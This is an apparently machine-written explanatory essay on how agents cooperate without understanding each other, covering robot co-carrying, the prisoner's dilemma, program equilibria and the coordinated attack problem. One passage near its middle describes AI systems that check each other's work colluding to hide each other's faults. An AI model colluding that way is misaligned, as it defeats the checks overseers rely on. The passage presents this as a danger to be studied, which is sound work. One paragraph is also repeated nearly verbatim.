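# Cooperation Between Agents That Do Not Fully Understand Each Other

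## What it means to cooperate with an agent one does not understand

Cooperation is action by two or more agents for their mutual benefit. The agents may be people, firms, states or AI systems, and they seldom know much about how the others reach their decisions. An agent's decision process is whatever inside it turns its information and aims into actions, such as a person's mind or a machine's program or neural network. An agent is opaque to others when they cannot inspect or follow this process, though they may see what the agent does and hear what it says. Two people can usually carry a table upstairs even though they are opaque to each other and neither could say how the other decides when to turn it at the landing.

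To help design robots for this kind of work, Mielke, Townsend and colleagues (2020) measured how people do it. In *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects*, 21 pairs moved a ten-kilogram board around a room. A coin toss decided who led, and only the leader saw the instructions. In half of the trials the follower wore a blindfold, so the two could communicate only through the forces they put on the board. A sideways push on a long object is ambiguous because the leader may want to shift the whole board or to turn it, and a follower at the far end can feel a twist in both cases. Although the blindfolded followers did not know where they were going, the board moved along a smooth path, close to the one a person's arm takes when reaching for something. Sideways shifts began with a recognisable sequence of twists, different from the sequence that began a turn. The partners also pushed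 against each other, and the forces that did not accelerate the board were about 20 times as large as those that did. Mielke and colleagues suspect that some of this extra force steadies the load and some of it signals intent.

Robots have begun to take the follower's role. In *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human-Humanoid Collaborative Transport*, Song, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to infer its partner's intended motion from the forces, and it carried loads with a person through narrow doorways. A follower can learn from such forces where the load is going, but not why the leader wants it there or how the leader decided when to turn.

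Cooperation may need full mutual understanding, or it may be enough that the parties agree on what to do and that each can give good reasons for its part to those it affects. The answer depends a good deal on what "understanding" covers.

### Five things one agent may know about another

An agent may know another agent's

- decision process;
- beliefs and aims, that is, what it takes to be true and what it wants;
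- strategy, that is, what it would do in each situation that could arise;
- next action;
- standards, that is, what others can hold it to because of a promise, a rule or a custom.

Ordinary cases show that one can know an agent's aims without knowing its mechanism, and its strategy without knowing its aims.

An agent can know another's aims without knowing how it makes decisions, and this may not be enough for them to cooperate. The philosopher David Hume, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help. Each knows what the other wants, and that the other feels no kindness towards him, without any theory of how the other's mind works. But neither helps, because neither trusts the other to return the favour, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual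 confidence and security".

It is just as common to know an agent's strategy without knowing its aims. A player in a repeated game may follow tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then doing whatever the other player did in the previous round. Anyone who knows that the player follows this rule can predict its move after any history of play. They cannot infer the player's aims from the rule, because a kind person, a coldly calculating one or a short computer program could all follow it.

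Carrying robots also show that an agent can predict its partner's next action without knowing the partner's strategy. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes a robot that predicts how the carried object will move next from its recent motion and a rough route. The predictor was trained on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a stretcher-like load, and had no model of what a partner believes or wants. In 108 trials with six people, the robot cut mean interaction work, a measure of physical effort, by 59% compared with a robot that only gave way to pushes, and by 20% compared with a hand-designed planner. The predictor helped mainly in turns; on straight stretches, assuming that the object would keep moving as before was about as accurate. The predictor could not be used to work out what the partner would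 do on finding the far door locked.

One agent can hold another to a standard without predicting whether the other will meet it. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder until Friday may have no idea whether it will come back on Friday, but still knows what they could fairly complain about if it does not. The philosopher Hans Bernard Schmid, whom Stephen Butterfill quotes in *Joint Action Lecture 07*, thinks that cooperation generally works this way. On his view, cooperators hold their partners to doing their part rather than predict that they will do it.

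Some of the five can be worked out from others. Given a complete description of an agent's decision process and unlimited computing power, one could work out its strategy, and from the strategy and the present situation, its next action. Standards cannot be worked out from any of these. For example, someone who could predict perfectly what the neighbour will do with the ladder still couldn't tell from that what he owes.

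### Three games

How much an agent needs to know also depends on how closely the parties' interests agree. Three small games illustrate different degrees of agreement. In each, two players choose at the same time without talking. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

In Hi-Lo the players want exactly the same thing and only have to match.

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
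|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each one leniency for confessing, which betrays the other. A prisoner defects by taking the offer and cooperates by staying silent.

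| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Hi-Lo has two equilibria in which the players pick a definite option, one where both choose High and one where both choose Low. Both choosing Low is an equilibrium despite its poor payoff, because a player who alone switches to High drops from 1 to 0. The stag hunt also has two, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. The concept assumes that each player correctly predicts the other's behaviour, as Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, but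 it does not explain how the players arrive at that prediction.

Average payoffs show how much a prediction of the other player's choice matters. Let p be the probability that the other player chooses High, Stag or Cooperate. In Hi-Lo, High gives 2p on average and Low gives 1 − p, so High is better whenever p is above one third. In the stag hunt, Stag gives 4p on average and Hare gives 3 for certain, so Stag is better only if p is above three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives 3p on average and defecting gives 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, so defecting is better for every p.

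A player who knows nothing about the other, and treats the two options as equally likely, picks High in Hi-Lo and does well with a partner who reasons the same way. In the stag hunt, two such players both hunt hares and miss the better outcome. Some theorists call it an assurance game because each hunter lacks assurance about what the other will do next. That assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A player needs to know only his own payoffs to see that defecting gives him more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and being certain that the other will cooperate only raises the payoff he expects from defecting. Knowing the other's strategy could help if that strategy responds to the player's own choice. With a partner who will cooperate if and only if the player does, he gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

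Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the parties' interests largely agree, as in Hi-Lo. Cooperation is broader and includes acting for mutual benefit when each party could gain by letting the other down. Such a conflict is called a social dilemma. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The stag hunt lies between Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma, since nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is sure to turn up, but turning up is risky because the partner might not. For the carriers, deciding when to turn the table on the landing is a coordination problem, and they also have a cooperation problem if one can quietly leave most of the weight to the other.

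Research on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs or robots) often blurs the line between cooperation and coordination. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) finds that the two words are used interchangeably, and that "cooperation" is defined in one place as sharing information and in another as having identical payoffs. As this report uses the terms, agents with identical payoffs would only need to coordinate. Separate terms are needed to express results such as the conclusion of the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly".

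### The demanding view and the modest view

On the demanding view, cooperation without insight into the other party is luck or exploitation. The games partly support this. A hunter who goes after the stag without such insight is gambling, and if he gets the payoff of 4, it is because his partner happened to gamble too. An agent that cooperates blindly in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0 whenever it meets a defector.

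The philosopher David Gauthier proposed solving this problem by cooperating only with those one recognises as cooperators. He thought this was feasible because people are at least "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they intend. Joseph Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, replied that having some chance of detecting intentions is not enough. If being exploited is worth 0, the chance of detecting a defector, multiplied by the payoff of mutual cooperation, must exceed the payoff of mutual defection. With the payoffs above (3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection), the conditional cooperator must succeed more than one time in three. Heath adds that each player's skill at detection must be common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on).

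An agent that can forecast another's behaviour well might detect defection without understanding the mind behind it. Dafoe and colleagues agree that agents need only know each other's strategies to find and sustain cooperation, but they write that agents can rarely recover a strategy from behaviour alone. There are too many possible strategies, no one can observe a strategy directly, and agents may have reason to misrepresent theirs. An agent therefore often does better to learn the causes of the other's behaviour, such as its preferences and beliefs.

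*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives an example of how a good record can mislead. An AI model that reliably helps a copy of itself may value the group's success for its own sake, and then it should keep helping even when the copy's rewards conflict with its own. Or it may help because copies share its goals, and then it should stop once their interests diverge. Until they diverge, the model behaves the same way in either case. When Perrault and Wilder ran frontier models through a simulated economy designed to separate such explanations, they found that the mechanisms behind the behaviour differed between models. This seems to me the best argument on the demanding side, because it applies even to a partner with a perfect record.

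This argument is the hardest for the other side to answer, because it applies even to a partner with a spotless history.

The modest view starts from the fact that people have never had such insight. Nobody has inspected the decision process of a business partner or a spouse, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that people may lack adequate access even to their own preferences. Butterfill asks whether two people moving a table through a door must plan around each other's intentions, as leading philosophical accounts of acting together imply, or only around the weight of the table and the width of the door. He argues that when there is one obvious route and one obvious way to divide the work, each can plan how two people in their position should move the table, and then do one part of it.

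Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, make a similar claim about whole societies. They argue that people with different values live together stably because conventions, norms and institutions manage their conflicts, even if their values never converge. Thinking more about the other party can even do harm. In public goods games, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that people may contribute more when they have to decide quickly.

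A small experiment with AI agents partly supports both views. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for two data scientists, Alice and Carol, each had a private reason, unrelated to the work, for avoiding the same task. In two of four runs, each agent disclosed that it had such a reason, and they agreed to take the matter together to a third person, Mary. One of them described the pair as "two unstated reasons pointing at each other". They agreed on what to do without knowing what the other was after, but only in runs where they had considered each other's motives. In another run, the agents never asked why the other wanted to avoid the task, and each deferred to Mary separately. Four runs are too few to settle much, but they suggest that suspecting the other agent has a reason may be enough for cooperation when the reason itself can't be known.

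If reliable expectations do not come from insight, a defender of the modest view still has to explain where they come from. Sometimes the situation supplies them, as with Butterfill's door, which has one obvious route, but many situations have several. People can also draw on a lifetime of experience with other people. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars which did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even when a car only inched forward at an intersection. Human drivers deal with that move every day, though they have no more access to the other driver's mind than a self-driving car does.

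## When agents can read each other's decision process

The demanding view requires insight into the other party, and computer programs let us work out what complete insight would bring. Suppose two people are about to play the prisoner's dilemma once. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each person writes a program to choose their move. Each program receives the other's source code, runs, and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". Game theorists call this a program game, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

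### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's one-line program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already found the same solution in the 1980s.

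If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the partner's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The player who switches can't get 5, because that requires a partner who cooperates with a defector, and this program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

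The program only compares two strings of characters, so it would work just as well if nobody could understand the code. But this also makes it fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, that one extra space is enough to break the scheme (Filan, 2026). So is writing the rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment also breaks it, although comments have no effect on what the program does. In each case, two players who both meant to cooperate end up with 1 each.

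The players could agree on the exact text beforehand, but then they rely on an agreement as well as on transparency. They could also give the program a list of acceptable partners. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object that somebody then has to do all the reasoning, before the game starts, about who belongs on the list.

### Cooperating on proof

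Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could do this reasoning itself. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so the theory can express statements about a program's output. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

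The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit the two rules. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove "□P implies P", where □P means "P has a proof", then one can prove P.

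Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A implies B.
2. In the same way, □B implies A.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Both programs find what they were searching for, and both cooperate.

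Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". If S had a proof, there would also be a proof that S has a proof, and the two together would give a proof of P. So □S implies □P. The theorem assumes that □P implies P, so □S implies P. This is what S states, so S now has a proof, and P follows.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. No real program can search infinitely many proofs, but a version that checks every proof up to some length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough.

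This does not mean that logic favours cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out how pairs of such programs play and checks the results with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. One of the programs is FairBot with a limit on proof length. Another cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. The table shows how each pair plays when the proof-length limits are high enough, with the row program's action first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

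| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Limited FairBot | Reversed FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Limited FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| Reversed FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Two copies of the reversed program defect on each other, even though the program sounds friendlier. Löb's theorem applies as before, except that each copy now searches for a proof of defection. When the reversed program meets the limited FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved this with a symmetry argument. Swapping the two actions throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

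FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though its owner would earn 5 if it defected. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test. FairBot passes it, but only if PrudentBot may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its partner will cooperate, but an inconsistent theory can prove anything, so FairBot would find such a proof even for a program that always defects.

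### Running the partner's program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that if the partner is, say, a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about what it will output. It might be easier to run the partner's program and see what it does. But if both programs try this, neither finishes, because each run of one program starts a new run of the other.

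*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a little randomness to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the partner's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the answer. When two such programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations by cooperating, and every earlier run then copies that answer. If ε is one in twenty, a chain takes twenty runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the earlier rounds played only in simulation.

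The probability ε has to be small enough that a partner can't gain by exploiting the program. A partner that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half. A partner that defects only some of the time can do slightly better, which lowers the limit to one third. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which exploiting a cooperator yields 4, so ε can be as high as two thirds.

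This program needs to run its partner, but not to understand it. Running the partner reveals only its next action, and this would work even if the partner were a neural network that nobody can interpret. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks cooperation requires insight into how the partner decides. However, the program needs access that people never have to each other, since nobody can run a copy of a colleague to see what she will do. The partner must also be unable to tell a simulated game from a real one, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues have the same worry about testing AI systems that can recognise a test.

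Players can cooperate without choosing the same method. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. His program either cooperates or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. A proof that his program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and therefore his program too. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. His program also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a partner with a small chance of cooperating with a defector. The program that looks for an exact copy defects against all of them. This is good evidence that the later methods are less brittle, because they were not designed to work together.

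Simulation gets harder with three players. Each program has to run two others, each of which has to run two more, and for small ε the number of runs grows without end. A program could run just one other, chosen at random, but the result may not show which player is at fault. The second player may have defected only because it ran the third, which defected. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have taken place. They also proved that without this shared sequence, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that comparing texts can.

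### Programs and strategies in competition

These results concern programs that experts designed to cooperate, but open competitions have gone less smoothly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs could read each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament, which he placed around 2014, where many programs just searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. If this was the same event, the two accounts of the winner conflict, but in both, contestants got little out of their opponents' code.

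Language models can read code much better than those entries did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still answered correctly for 84.2%, so it can't have relied much on the names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

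Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs of their own. The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and lower each other's scores by taking coins of the other's colour. Before each new stage, of ten in total, an agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other during play. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

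The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time, as the agents found that variants of tit-for-tat did nearly as well as anything else. These variants respond to the opponent's moves, so they don't need its code. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types multiply, both the non-deceptive and the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, while plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. Each program played ten rounds, so the cooperation may have come more from repetition than from open code, and the design doesn't separate the two.

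Glass replaced the programs with strategies written in ordinary language. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or takes them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played dictator to all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Glass assumed that extra money matters less the more one has, so an equal split gave the recipient about five times as much value as it took from the dictator.

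A strategy called Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, won with a total of 59.06. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43. The result does not depend much on which model is the judge, since two other models agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions. But the judge had to choose an outcome when Mirror met Mirror, because sharing and taking both fit the two texts and there is no proof search to settle the matter, as there is with FairBot. It chose sharing, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

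Some of the conditional sharers also took from each other. A strategy called Cooperation coalition takes from agents that always share, because they subsidise takers. Another, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an agent that always shares. Chivalry therefore takes from Cooperation coalition, which also takes from Chivalry. Each can read the other's complete strategy, but they still take from each other because they have different standards for whom to share with.

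### Seeing only part of the partner

Agents will often know something about each other's programs without having the code, for example that both run on the same model. Oesterheld and co-authors studied a simple case of this in 2023. In their games, as Duclaux and colleagues describe them, each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are and sets its probability of cooperating based on that number.

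Suppose two programs each cooperate when their measured similarity is high and defect when it is low, and identical programs always score high. If one player secretly switches to a defecting program and the partner's program detects the change with probability q, the defector gets 1 with probability q and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4q. A player who keeps the original program gets 3, so switching is worthwhile only if q is below one half. The measure can therefore support cooperation without revealing how the partner works, as long as it changes when the partner becomes a defector.

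Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this last point. If each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other program sees, and players don't randomise over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, knowing that two agents come from the same company doesn't help them cooperate if a defector could also come from that company.

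They also measured how much information programs need about each other to cooperate, using a set of eight programs. Transparency ran from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learned exactly which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if it was likely enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency. With a probability threshold of 0.8 and information that reflected how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

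I would not read much into the exact figures. They come from eight simple programs, and the results for two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the assumed answer to that problem is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. Developers sometimes have AI systems check each other's work. If two systems both gain by keeping quiet about each other's faults, but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating then means colluding against the people who rely on the checks, and more transparency between the two systems would make the checks less reliable. The argument is sound within the model, but nobody has yet shown that the thresholds apply to large language models.

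### Many outcomes remain equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem, which is less encouraging than his solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest that the others can hold that player to if the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player whose partner defects can always defect too. If the players can produce a combination of payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, with or without randomising, and it gives each player at least this minimum, then some program equilibrium produces it. The program used in that equilibrium specifies a part for each player and punishes anyone whose program has a different text.

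Some of these equilibria are very unfair. In one, the first player always cooperates, while the second tosses a coin and cooperates only on heads. The first player gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. The first player knows the full arrangement but has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would earn it at most 1.

Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can't do better than submit the same. The worse equilibrium of Hi-Lo remains too, because a program that always chooses Low does so regardless of the other program's code.

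Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria among their eight programs under full transparency and found three groups. Everyone cooperates in the first and defects in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which the players randomise between programs and both cooperate with probability 11/18. The limited FairBot was the only program that both players used, at least some of the time, in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

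There are reasons to expect the better equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful programs become more common, and every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. Glass's game also has an equilibrium in which everyone always takes. He argues that a sensible player would avoid it, because Cooperation coalition does at least as well as taking from everyone against each of the nine strategies, and better against some. A player who thinks any of the nine might turn up should therefore never choose to take from everyone.

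Both arguments rely on something besides the code. One assumes a population in which successful programs spread, and the other assumes players who are unsure what they will face. In a single game, the programs can read each other, but the two programmers must choose them before seeing each other's code. A programmer who is sure that the other will submit a program that always defects loses nothing by doing the same, and one who wants to use Tennenholtz's program has to guess the other program's exact text, including the spaces.

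## Common knowledge and what agents must know of each other's knowledge

The two programmers in a program game could stop guessing if they wrote to each other before submitting their programs. But messages sometimes get lost, and a sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the other has read the plan. According to a well-known argument, this small doubt makes coordination impossible, however many messages get through. If the argument is sound, agents who act together need far more knowledge of each other than anyone seems to have.

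A group has mutual knowledge of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If two colleagues each read a private email about a fire drill, they have mutual knowledge of it. Announcing the drill to both of them in the same room seems to give them common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* reports that Hume thought useful conventions would disappear without something like common knowledge, and that David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of it in 1969. Some philosophers also hold that acting together requires common knowledge.

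### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Computer scientists call the argument the coordinated attack problem. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) adapts a version from Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in which two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. The general of the first division learns whether the enemy is prepared. The divisions win if both attack an unprepared enemy at dawn, but lose if the enemy is prepared or only one division attacks. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

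Suppose the first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends word to attack. The second general gets the message, but he realises that the first can't tell whether it arrived and may therefore stay put. So he sends a confirmation. When it arrives, the first general knows that his message got through, but the second doesn't know whether the confirmation did, so he still has to worry that the first will stay put.

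*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof that no number of confirmations is enough. Applied to the generals, the proof is as follows.

1. Suppose that some number of delivered messages guarantees a joint attack, and let n be the smallest such number. It can't be zero, because without a message the second general doesn't know that the enemy is unprepared.
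2. Whoever sends the nth message can't tell whether it arrives. For all he knows, only n − 1 messages got through.
3. With n − 1 messages there is no guarantee, because n is the smallest number that gives one. So the sender can't be sure that the other will attack, and he stays where he is.
4. But then n messages don't guarantee a joint attack either, which contradicts the first step.

Each delivered message adds one layer of knowledge about what the other general knows. Common knowledge has infinitely many layers, so the generals never reach it.

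This result is hard to believe. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals back at court, explaining to their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". The obvious objection is that the proof assumes each general needs a guarantee that the other will attack. People arrange to meet for lunch without a guarantee, and a general who was 99% sure of his colleague would presumably attack.

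### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that the trouble can persist even if players only weigh probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose whether to act or hold back. A fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad. In good conditions, each gets 10 if both act, and a player who acts alone loses 20. In bad conditions, anyone who acts loses 20 whatever the other does. Holding back always gives 0.

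Only Ann sees the coin. If conditions are good, her computer sends a message to Bob's, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so on average 99 messages arrive before one is lost and the exchange stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides what to do.

A player in good conditions should act only if the chance p that the other acts is above two thirds, because only then is the average payoff from acting, 10p − 20(1 − p), positive.

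Ann holds back if conditions are bad. If Bob has received nothing, either conditions are bad, or they are good and the first message got lost. The odds are 1 to 0.01 in favor of bad conditions, so he is 99% sure of them and holds back too.

Now suppose that conditions are good and Ann's computer has sent one message but received no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that her message got lost is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.5025. In that case Bob has received nothing and holds back. Even if Ann were certain that Bob would act in the other case, her expected payoff from acting would be 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −5.08, so she holds back.

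If Bob's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more, either the reply got lost or Ann's next message did, with the same odds as before. If the reply got lost, Ann is in the position just described, and Bob can work out that she holds back. His average from acting is therefore again at most −5.08. The same reasoning applies to Ann when her computer has sent two messages, to Bob when his has sent two, and so on. They both hold back even after a hundred messages, although each knows that conditions are good, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred levels.

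A more reliable network doesn't help, because even if only one message in a million got lost, a player who hears nothing would still think it slightly more likely than not that their own last message was the one lost. The size of the loss from acting alone matters more. If it were 9 instead of 20, a player would need only a 47% chance that the other acts, and the argument would fail at Ann's first decision.

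### High probability in place of certainty

The result depends on four assumptions.

- Each player decides after seeing the messages, and nothing binds them to an earlier plan.
- Every message gets a reply, so someone is always in doubt about the last one.
- Acting alone costs more than acting together earns, and a player who holds back loses nothing by it.
- It is common knowledge that both players are rational, which here means that they choose whatever has the highest expected payoff.

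Morris and Shin show that giving up any one of the first three can make coordination possible. Suppose first that a commander writes binding orders before the coin toss. Ann is to act whenever conditions are good, and Bob is to act if he has received at least one message. In good conditions, these orders fail only when the first message is lost, and Ann earns 9.7 on average and Bob 9.9. But if Ann may reconsider when no reply comes, she faces a 0.5025 probability that her message was lost, and she backs out. Any plan that tells the players to act after some number of messages has a similar weak point. The exchange rarely stops exactly there, but a player who knows that it may have done so has good reason to abandon the plan. One way to prevent players from reconsidering is to have them submit programs that play on their behalf, as in a program game.

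The players can also switch off the automatic replies, so that Ann's computer sends one message and nobody confirms it. If Ann expects Bob to act whenever the message reaches him, she is 99% sure that he will act, and acting gives her 9.7 on average. If Bob gets the message, he knows that conditions are good and expects Ann to act. Neither can do better by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to always hold back, so the message makes coordination possible but doesn't ensure it.

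Morris and Shin explain why fewer messages work better than more here, using the idea of common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. Common p-belief is like common knowledge, except that people only have to be sure to degree p instead of knowing. For example, a fact is common 0.99-belief if everyone is at least 99% sure of it, at least 99% sure that the others are too, and so on. When the single message arrives, Bob is certain that conditions are good, and Ann is certain of it too and 99% sure that Bob got the message. That makes it common 0.99-belief that conditions are good. With endless replies, the players are certain of many levels of each other's knowledge, but there is always a level at which one of them is less than 50% sure of the next. So it is never common p-belief that conditions are good, for any p of one half or more.

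This is much weaker than common knowledge, and it is often enough. If the players have finitely many options, and each strictly prefers to keep to a plan when the payoffs are common knowledge, then they will also keep to it when the payoffs are common p-belief for some p below 1. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, any p above two thirds is high enough.

How much shared belief they need also depends on how closely their interests agree. Suppose a player who holds back while the other acts also loses 20. Ann and Bob now want exactly the same thing, as in Hi-Lo, and acting is better whenever the chance that the other acts is above two fifths. Because this threshold is below one half, near-even doubt about the last message is no longer enough to start the collapse. Morris and Shin's general result implies that if conditions are good 99% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both act at least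 97% of the time, whatever message system they use. Agents with a common goal can therefore tolerate a good deal of doubt about what the other knows, much more than agents in something like a stag hunt can.

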